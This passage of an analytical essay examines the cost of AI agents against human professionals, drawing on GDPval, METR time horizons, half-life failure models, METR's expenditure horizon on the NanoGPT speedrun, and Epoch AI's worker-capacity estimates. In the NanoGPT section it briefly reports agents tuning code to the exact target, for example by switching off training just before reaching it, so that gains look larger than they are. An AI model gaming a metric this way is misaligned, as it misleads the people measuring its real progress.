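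OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for the grading. An expert from the relevant occupation read the request, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from a professional and from models, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each version. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

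Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 produced better work than the professional 39.0% of the time.

The "100 times" figure compares the expert's hours and wages with the model's running time and token bill, leaving out the time people spend reading, correcting or replacing the result. An appendix to the paper adds these costs. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation, and an expert needed 109 minutes, or $86, to assess a model's deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the saving in three situations: someone uses the model's result unchecked, reviews one attempt and does the task themselves if it is judged worse than the professional's, or keeps reviewing new attempts until one is judged better. The table shows how many times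 cheaper each is than an unaided expert.

| Model | Win rate | Unchecked | One attempt, then redo | Retry until it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody checks its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper once checking is included. It is 90 times faster unchecked, but with checking it is 1.12 times faster with one attempt and 1.39 times faster with retries. GPT-4o is by far the cheapest model per attempt, but it is the only one on the list that loses money. Checking an attempt costs $86 and a professional's work costs $361, so a model has to win about 24% of the time to break even, and GPT-4o wins less often than that.

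These figures have errors in both directions. The retry column assumes each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but evidence on repeated failures makes this doubtful. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the column is too pessimistic, because the professional will improve the instructions each time and get quicker at reviewing. They also say they leave out the cost of checking the human's work, the chance that it is bad as well, and the cost of a rare disastrous mistake.

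The biggest distortion probably comes from the standard of success, since work that loses to that of an expert with 14 years' experience may still be usable. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings called it bad or catastrophic. If only that 29% needed redoing, about 18% of all GPT-5's attempts would fail, the expected cost would be about $151, and GPT-5 would be 2.4 times cheaper than the expert. For a firm that is happy with adequate work, 2.4 is a fairer estimate than 1.18.

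Scores have since risen a good deal, and by February 2026 the best was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. If ties count as acceptable and OpenAI's review time is unchanged, the formula makes such a model about twice as cheap as the expert. Better models can't raise the saving beyond 4.2 times ($361 divided by $86) unless the reviews also get shorter.

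Newer models mostly appear on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed chance of winning. Claude Opus 5 reached 1861 in July 2026 against a human baseline of 1000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Under the usual formula, a gap of 861 points means winning more than 99% of comparisons. That percentage should not go into the cost formula, because another AI model did the judging in the version that Brand and Burnham examined, and a client might not accept work that an AI judge prefers.

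GDPval-AA also shows that cheaper work can be worse. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

### What such benchmarks leave out

Brand and Burnham think that benchmarks like GDPval track usefulness, but that a perfect score wouldn't mean a model could take over a profession. Their main complaint is that the tasks are too tidy, with no exchange of messages, no irrelevant files and no company policy. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a quote for a client, and the price list comes attached. In practice, an account manager would have to find the current price list among old ones, know what the company has promised this client before, and perhaps call to ask what the client wants.

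In a side experiment at OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5's results got worse, largely because it had trouble working out the missing context. The benchmark leaves out the cost of writing complete instructions, which for a short task may be as large as the cost of the review.

Brand and Burnham also make smaller criticisms of GDPval. More than half of its tasks depend on live web research, and online sources disappear. About 5% require a forecast or analysis of a period that has now passed, so a model can look up what happened. It is unclear whether graders judge a deliverable as a paying customer would or by its appearance.

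Of the three benchmarks reviewed, the Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for real clients, mostly design, video and other multimedia work. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost the clients about $600. In February 2026 the best model did 4% of them at least as well as the freelancer. At that rate an agent saves money only if the attempt and the review together cost less than $24. By November Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which raises the limit to about $248. Any change in the cost of an attempt probably mattered little compared with the higher success rate, which turned a nearly useless agent into one that could save money on an ordinary project.

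### Two studies that price results instead of attempts

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with junior office workers in China on 100 jobs that practitioners had asked for, such as reworking a report or filling in a spreadsheet. The workers took an average of 2.32 hours per job. The researchers estimated the market price of a job at $6.86, based on what practitioners had paid for similar work or on experts' estimates. Programs scored the files, giving zero to any that a user couldn't open or use and deducting points for damage the user would have to repair.

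The five models cost between $0.22 and $1.76 a task. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 out of 100 at $1.48 a task, while people scored 27.79. Both scores are low, which suggests strict marking. If a score above 50 counts as a success, people succeeded on 21% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 on 14%. Each success cost $32.65 for people and $10.59 for GLM-5.2. Before any spending on review, the model was therefore 3.1 times cheaper per success, compared with 4.6 times cheaper per attempt. The comparison favours the people, because Zhou and colleagues kept the best of at least two human submissions for each task but counted the price of only one.

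These numbers are based on a wage of about $3 an hour. If the worker were paid ten times as much, GLM-5.2's cost advantage would look ten times larger, but the quality of its files would be the same. The study also tested none of the leading American models, so it is a better guide to how the cost gap shrinks than to its size in late 2026.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) priced work that needs no human reviewer. It gave agents 45 minutes to write each new training exercise for an AI model, a job normally done by experts. Software and another AI model checked every exercise. An exercise counted as usable if it had no disqualifying defect, such as a leaked answer, and if the model in training solved it one to four times in six tries.

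An attempt cost $0.50 with the cheapest agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and $5.77 with the most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek produced 5 usable exercises in 48 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 10. Including rejected work, a usable exercise therefore cost $4.81 with DeepSeek, almost ten times the cost of an attempt, and $27.69 with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly five times. DeepSeek produced the cheapest usable exercises despite having the lowest success rate. With no human review and no human to fall back on, the formula reduces to a/p, the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so the model's price per token matters again.

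Luo and colleagues also gave one agent, Kimi K3, three hours instead of 45 minutes. It produced about three times as many usable exercises, and the cost of each rose from $11.88 to $12.62. These figures exclude the cost of the automatic checks, and the study gives no cost for an expert doing the same job. But if an expert needed even an hour to produce a usable exercise, every agent on the list would be cheaper than the expert at American wages.

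### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

An Nvidia vice president has said that one team's AI bill is larger than its payroll. This can happen even when each attempt is cheap, because the bill also depends on the number of attempts, which can grow almost without limit.

Suppose an engineer costs a firm $300,000 a year, which is $1,200 for each of 250 working days, or $150 an hour. At $7.09 per coding task, the September figure for GPT-6 Astra, the engineer's agents cost more than the engineer once they attempt 170 tasks a day. An engineer is unlikely to type 170 requests a day, but agents that start other agents can easily reach that number. Each task still costs only about as much as three minutes of the engineer's time, so the firm can spend more on AI than on people even though each task costs far less than it would if a person did it.

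An engineer would need 28 hours to check 170 results at ten minutes each, so a team with a bill of this size must be relying on automatic tests, leaving most of the output unread, or discarding much of it. Part of the bill may not be for labour, because teams that develop AI also pay for the computing used in training runs and experiments, which extra employees could not replace.

Total spending also rises because tasks get larger and buyers choose stronger settings. Claude Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output prices, but it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, and its average task cost 20% more even after a cut in the price of cached text. On the same index, its second-highest effort setting scored 65 at $2.72 a task, and its highest scored 66 at $3.76. On a $700 task, each percentage point of success is worth $7, so the extra $1.04 pays for itself if the highest setting raises the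 chance of success by even a sixth of a percentage point.

A large bill can therefore be worth paying, but its size doesn't show that. If the firm would have paid an engineer to do only 40 of the 170 daily tasks, the labour savings on those 40 have to cover the cost of all 170. At $7.09 each, the full set costs about $1,205 a day, or $30 for each task the firm wanted. That is the cost of 12 minutes of the engineer's time, which is less than the firm would pay for an hour's work but more than it would pay for a five-minute fix.

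## Does the cost advantage last as tasks get longer?

An agent attempts most office tasks for a few dollars. But on work that takes a professional a week, it has to reread a much longer record at every step and fails more often, so the buyer may pay for several attempts. The professional's bill grows only in proportion to the hours. Two analyses of METR's data disagree about whether the agent stays cheap on longer tasks.

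### Ord's hourly costs

The dispute began in December 2025 with *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how the hourly cost of AI agents was changing. Ord defines hourly cost as the price of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours of human work. If an agent spends $10 on a task at its two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

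If the cost of a task rises at the same pace as the horizon, the hourly cost stays the same. If the task cost rises faster, new records come partly from heavier spending, and businesses become less likely to pay for the best agents. Ord compares this outcome to Formula 1 racing.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR deliberately spends well past the point where a model stops improving. He instead used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots the budget per task against the time horizon a model reaches on that budget, on logarithmic axes. The human engineers' curve is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

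On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touched its curve. The point of contact, which Ord calls the sweet spot, gives the agent's lowest hourly cost. Below that budget, spending 1% more extends the horizon by more than 1%. Above it, the gain shrinks until 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%, which Ord calls the saturation point.

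A human engineer costs $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each model is cheapest per hour, the cost ranges from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, and it climbs steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the point where extra spending barely lengthened the tasks it could complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the budget per task rose from about $10 to $240. On 1.5-hour tasks, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per task, compared with $180 for an engineer.

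Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord was also puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, supports this because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord also notes that the chart covers few models, that some curves jump at the end because the model gives its answer only at the last moment, and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date. The price problem is the most damaging,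 because much of the apparent upward trend depends on o3 and GPT-5.

### A reply from the same data

In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong responded to Ord using METR's records of individual runs. The critic calculated each run's cost by multiplying its token count by the model's average price, then divided that by what a professional would have cost. Among completed tasks whose length was close to each model's 50% horizon, the median cost for current frontier models was roughly 3% of the human cost. This percentage had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

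A second test measured how long a task models can complete within a buyer's spending limit. The critic multiplied the estimated chance that a model solves a task of a given length by the estimated chance that a solved task stays under the limit. The affordable horizon is the task length at which this product is 50%. Spending limits lower the horizon modestly and exclude some models, but they don't slow its growth. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or absent. At $120 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost of a two-hour task is $7.50.

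The critic also explains why Ord's costs came out so high. The budget on METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and METR counted runs that reached it unfinished as failures. Most successful runs cost far less. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it. Once GPT-5 could spend more than $10 a task, its horizon rose from about 2 hours to 3.5, largely because it began to finish tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, yet a horizon in that range required a limit of more than $10. Across models, the critic found that Ord's method gave 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost.

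The critic is right, since a firm that lets its staff spend up to $200 a night on hotels doesn't pay $200 for every night. Ord's figures are still useful for showing how quickly the returns fall when a buyer raises the limit to get the last bit of ability out of a model.

The main problem with the 3% figure is that it counts only successful runs. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail, so each success costs 6% of the human price if a failure costs as much as a success, and 12% if a failure costs three times as much. Failures can easily cost more, as Bai and colleagues found with software bugs that no model could fix. When the critic included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and hardly moved for most other models. A median also barely reflects the few very expensive runs, which a buyer still has to pay for.

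The cost of a model's successes is also a poor guide to the cost of other tasks of the same length, because the model tends to solve the ones that are cheap for it. The critic concedes this but points out that at the 80% horizon, where the model solves most tasks, the ratio of the agent's cost to the engineer's is still far below 1. A ratio of 3% is probably too low for a completed task, but even if the true ratio is four times higher, the agent is about eight times cheaper than the engineer, before counting the cost of human review.

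Both analyses also use METR's human times, which contain errors. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That change would lower Ord's hourly costs by 22% to 32%, which is small compared with the disagreement between Ord and the critic.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply. In February 2026, he had written in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that METR's horizons might keep growing partly because more is spent on running the models, and that a benchmark that ignores cost might not reveal the problem. The critic's spending limits test that worry directly, and it does not hold up on METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to another of Ord's essays with a different objection, that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. A record that is expensive to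 set may be cheap to match a few months later, as GPT-6 Astra's was.

If the 3% ratio still held for the week-long tasks that the best models could do by November 2026, a 40-hour task worth $4,800 of an engineer's time would cost about $144 per successful run. This is an extrapolation, because the METR suite behind the ratio has no tasks that long.

### The half-life model

Both sides of the dispute concentrated on tasks near the horizon. On longer tasks, the cost depends on how quickly the success rate falls. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for every minute of human work in the task. The success rate then falls in the same way as radioactivity:

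success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord suggests that a long task is a series of smaller ones, all of which the agent must get right, and that it seldom recovers from a mistake. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

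The model also gives a break-even point. Suppose that an attempt costs 3% of the professional's price at any length, that the buyer finds out for free whether it succeeded, and that every retry has the same chance as the first attempt. The buyer then needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average, so

agent's cost / professional's cost = 0.03 × 2^(t/h)

The agent costs as much as the human expert when 2^(t/h) is about 33, where t is the task length and h is the agent's horizon. Since 2^5 is 32, that happens at about five horizons, or ten hours for an agent with a two-hour horizon. If cheaper tokens cut the cost of each attempt tenfold, break-even would move only to about 8.4 horizons, or 17 hours. Doubling the horizon would move it to 20 hours, even with no change in price.

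Buyers usually have to pay to find out whether an attempt succeeded. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which Ord names as one reason they may not represent other work. If a person must review each attempt, and a review costs a tenth of what the professional would charge for the task, each attempt costs 13% of that charge and the break-even task length falls to about three horizons.

A retry after a failure is less likely to succeed than the first attempt. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The 83% figure comes from Fithian's analysis, which Zhao (2026) uses in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao also estimates how often two attempts at one task both succeed. The median estimate for frontier models, combined with the slope of 0.8 in GPT-5's success curve, implies about 43% for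 a task at the 50% horizon, compared with 25% for independent attempts. After one failure, the next attempt would succeed about 14% of the time instead of 50%.

A second attempt that costs 3% of the human price is still a good buy with a 14% chance of success. Including a review raises the cost to 13% of the human price, which is hardly worth paying for the same chance.

The lack of independence between attempts affects the size of the saving more than the break-even point. A buyer who makes one attempt and hands any failure to the professional saves money whenever the chance of success is above 3%, which under the half-life model again means tasks of up to about five horizons. At two horizons, though, this buyer pays 78% of the professional's price, compared with 12% if retries were independent.

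### A gentler decline

Other results from METR's tasks fit a constant failure rate less well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the models' 80% horizons at four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, where the half-life model predicts about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the data. This is a standard curve for how long things last, with a second parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes over time:

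success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Ord reports values of around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life model, an agent with k = 0.6 does better on tasks beyond its horizon and worse on short ones. With a 40-hour horizon, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes under the half-life model.

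The table shows the agent's expected cost as a share of the professional's, again assuming that each attempt costs 3% of the professional's cost, detecting failure costs nothing and retries are independent. The last column uses the curve METR fits, with the slope that fits GPT-5 (b = 0.8).

| Task length | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 6% | 6% | 6% |
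| 2 horizons | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 horizons | 96% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 horizons | 31 times | 47% | 22% |
| 20 horizons | 31,000 times | 2 times | 36% |
| Break-even | 5 horizons | 15 horizons | 77 horizons |

The three curves all look reasonable near the horizon, where most of the data lie, but for tasks ten times as long as the horizon they differ by a factor of more than 100. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible on general grounds. METR's fit also gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull's, so both ends of the curve are very uncertain.

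The gentler columns may also be too optimistic, because success can fall slowly with task length even if the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent succeeds at some short tasks of both kinds, but the long tasks it completes are almost all easy ones, where the success rate falls slowly. The overall curve then bends just as if the risk fell during each task. Ord raised this possibility in the half-life paper, and Zhao proves that METR's curve alone can't rule it out.

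Repeated runs are more informative because they show how consistently a model passes or fails the same task. Zhao's analysis of them finds no clear evidence, for any model, that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, it suggests that either the risk rises within a task, as it would if errors compound, or tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. In the later release, that finding disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

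The explanation that some tasks are easy and others hard is worse for a buyer, because retries on the hard ones will mostly fail too. The Weibull and METR columns therefore estimate the chance that a first attempt succeeds better than they estimate the cost of retrying until one does. On a task ten horizons long, METR's curve gives a first attempt a 14% chance of success, which makes the attempt well worth 3% of a professional's price if a program can check the result.

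### The expenditure horizon

The tasks in these analyses have a clear end, but research often doesn't, because more effort can nearly always bring a little more progress. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would each achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

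RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, had already shown this pattern. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. RE-Bench did not use the time at which humans overtook agents as a measure of ability, and its cost comparison excluded the experiments' computing costs.

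The new measure includes that computing. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, over 82 successive records.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours in total on six of their records. Those records brought a combined improvement of 9.8%, so each 1% took roughly 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% had stayed surprisingly stable since early 2025.

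The $2,500 figure is probably too low because it leaves out the research papers some contributors drew on and much of their thinking time. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, or around 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The records in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so counting background time at that rate would more than double the human cost.

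METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve the record from March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and run many experiments at once. METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. The gains claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons from about $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human effort would have produced a 4% improvement.

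Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Even free tokens would have cut the bill by less than a third, so low token prices save much less in this kind of research than on a report or a spreadsheet. METR thinks its harness was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less, but expects this would hardly change the expenditure horizon because the agents' progress had levelled off.

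The horizon is more sensitive to the assumed price of human progress, as METR's own check shows.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the human cost is really twice METR's estimate, the agents look considerably better than the headline figures.

### Why more money buys less

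Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if it beats a person at a budget of $1,000. METR's researchers explain this with an apple-picking model. An agent quickly picks the apples on the low branches, which are the kinds of improvement it knows how to find, and leaves none there for a second agent. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. The model predicts that an agent's advantage depends on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, not on how much people have done.

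The agents' work on NanoGPT fits this account. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed gained. Some of the rest worked only because the agent had tuned the program to the exact target, for example by switching off part of the training just before the model reached it. GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data impressed the maintainer most. The agent found it by studying how long each step took, as a human engineer might.

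METR's starting point probably lowered the agents' scores, because the March record already contained some improvements by AI. When METR tried an older starting point, from November 2024, the agents used later records that they appeared to remember from their training data. This would have raised their scores, so METR set those runs aside.

The expenditure horizon also measures only agents working alone, although a researcher working with an agent might do better than either. It suits problems where progress is steady and can be checked cheaply against a single score. Testing a new way of training a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computing, so an agent can't try 650 versions.

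### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the first results underwhelming but noted that the newest models could change that. Later models have gone further on a related problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models on the optimizer version of the contest, in which agents improve the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. Each model's result is the share of the gap it closed between a starting score and a target. The table gives the best results of five models. The shares after 24 hours are calculated from the published scores.

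| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at best | Listed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Claude Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. Its returns also diminished, from 41% of the gap in the first day to about 5 percentage points a day over the next week. A model that keeps improving for a week should have a longer expenditure horizon than one that levels off early, but it is unclear how much longer, because these scores track progress against time rather than money and the two contests reward different improvements.

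If an agent ever beats people at every budget, the two curves won't cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. In that case, METR suggests comparing what the agent and the person each spend to reach the same score, which is again the cost ratio.

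## How many instances can run at once?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run GPT-5 as about 7 million human-equivalent workers. Each one is the computing capacity needed to do one person's daily work on tasks the model can do. GPT-5 could do only part of most jobs, so the estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

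The calculation starts with the chips available to run models. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the use of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and devoted 44% of them, or 480,000, to running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent as the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. At full speed, 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Fetching data from memory slows chips down, so Epoch AI assumed they run at 5% to 30% of full speed, which leaves around 10^25 operations a day.

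To convert operations into tokens, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Each token then takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so 10^25 operations a day produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens. A second estimate comes from ChatGPT's traffic. Four billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

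Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. At the human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same 19 trillion would support only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so the median is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

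It also counts days of work, not copies running at the same moment. 19 trillion tokens spread over 24 hours is 220 million a second, enough for 2.2 to 3.7 million instances each writing 60 to 100 tokens a second.

### Why the methods disagree

An older way to count AI workers divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day are enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. The 80 million figure is 800 times larger, which is closer to the stated factor of 500.

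Most of that gap arises because GPT-5, writing at the speed of human thought (a little over 8 tokens a second), needs about 4 × 10^12 operations a second, some 230 times fewer than the brain figure. The remaining factor of three arises because the brain method assumes that workers think around the clock, while the token method assumes an eight-hour day. The main question is therefore whether a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do a person's work. GPT-5 plainly didn't for the tasks it could already do, but nobody knows how much computing will be needed for tasks that no model can do yet. The brain figure is also very uncertain.

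The figures of 80 million and 2.4 to 24 million also differ because a person thinks through about 30,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many on an hour's worth of software work. METR's tasks are the better basis because they measure finished work instead of text, but they cover only software. Epoch AI points out, for example, that GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through.

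Some estimates start from revenue instead. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in March 2026. One of its methods divides the roughly $90 billion that AI providers earn in a year by the cost of an AI worker, about $1,100 a month. Each worker is assumed to write 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, a constant 100 tokens a second. That is 12 times the human thinking rate and within the range of GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks. The agreement between 6.8 million and Epoch AI's 7 million is a coincidence, because 01.me counts the work that customers worldwide already pay for and Epoch AI counts what one company's chips could do.

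### The sum with figures from 2026

Epoch AI has since estimated token capacity in more detail in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The estimate assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Epoch AI corrected the theoretical speeds with results from 111 real test runs. The result depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it writes.

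| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Reading 16 times as much text cuts the output 40-fold. An agent several hours into a job has a long record to read, so the 500 million figure is the most relevant to professional work. It is probably somewhat low, because the calculation assumes that the chips reprocess the whole record for every request, while real services cache most of it.

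Capacity has grown since then. Li, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, found in November 2026 that the chips' combined capacity for serving agents had risen much faster than their raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. Newer chips have more and faster memory and better links to each other, and Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, argues for counting these when comparing chips. Applying the growth rate to the figure for long records gives

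500 million × 4.6 = 2.3 billion tokens a second

2.3 billion × 86,400 seconds = 199 trillion tokens a day

*OSWorld 2.0* provides newer figures for tokens per task, from desktop tasks that take a person 1.6 hours each. Scaled up to an eight-hour human workday, Claude Opus 4.8's output is 1.12 million tokens and GPT-5.5's is 185,000. The table divides 199 trillion by these two figures and the two older ones.

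| Tokens for a person's day of work | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| 185,000 (GPT-5.5, desktop tasks) | 1.07 billion |
| 240,000 (human thinking) | 830 million |
| 1.12 million (Claude Opus 4.8, desktop tasks) | 177 million |
| 8 million (GPT-5, software tasks, upper end) | 25 million |

The figures for the desktop tasks assume that every attempt succeeds, but Claude Opus 4.8 finished only 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13%. Counting only finished tasks lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 from 177 million to 37 million and the figure for GPT-5.5 from 1.07 billion to 140 million. This undervalues the agents' work, since a nearly complete expense claim is worth something, but it is closer to what an employer gets.

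OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A quarter of 177 million workers is 44 million. If the three companies use 44% of their capacity to run models, as OpenAI did in the 2025 estimate, they could run about 20 million workers between them, or 6 to 7 million each on average. The 2025 estimate was about the same for OpenAI alone, even though there are now more chips, because it left out the computing needed to read long records. With records of 25,000 tokens, the new estimate would be 12 times higher.

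Actual traffic is lower than the chips' capacity. The newsletter Exponential View, whose figure Epoch AI uses, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Most of these are tokens that models read. If models read between 8 and 25 tokens for each one they write, they write 17 to 48 trillion tokens a day in total. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate, that is the work of 15 to 43 million people. This casts doubt on the 2025 estimate that OpenAI's models alone wrote 19 trillion tokens a day, which was either too high or included text that the models only read.

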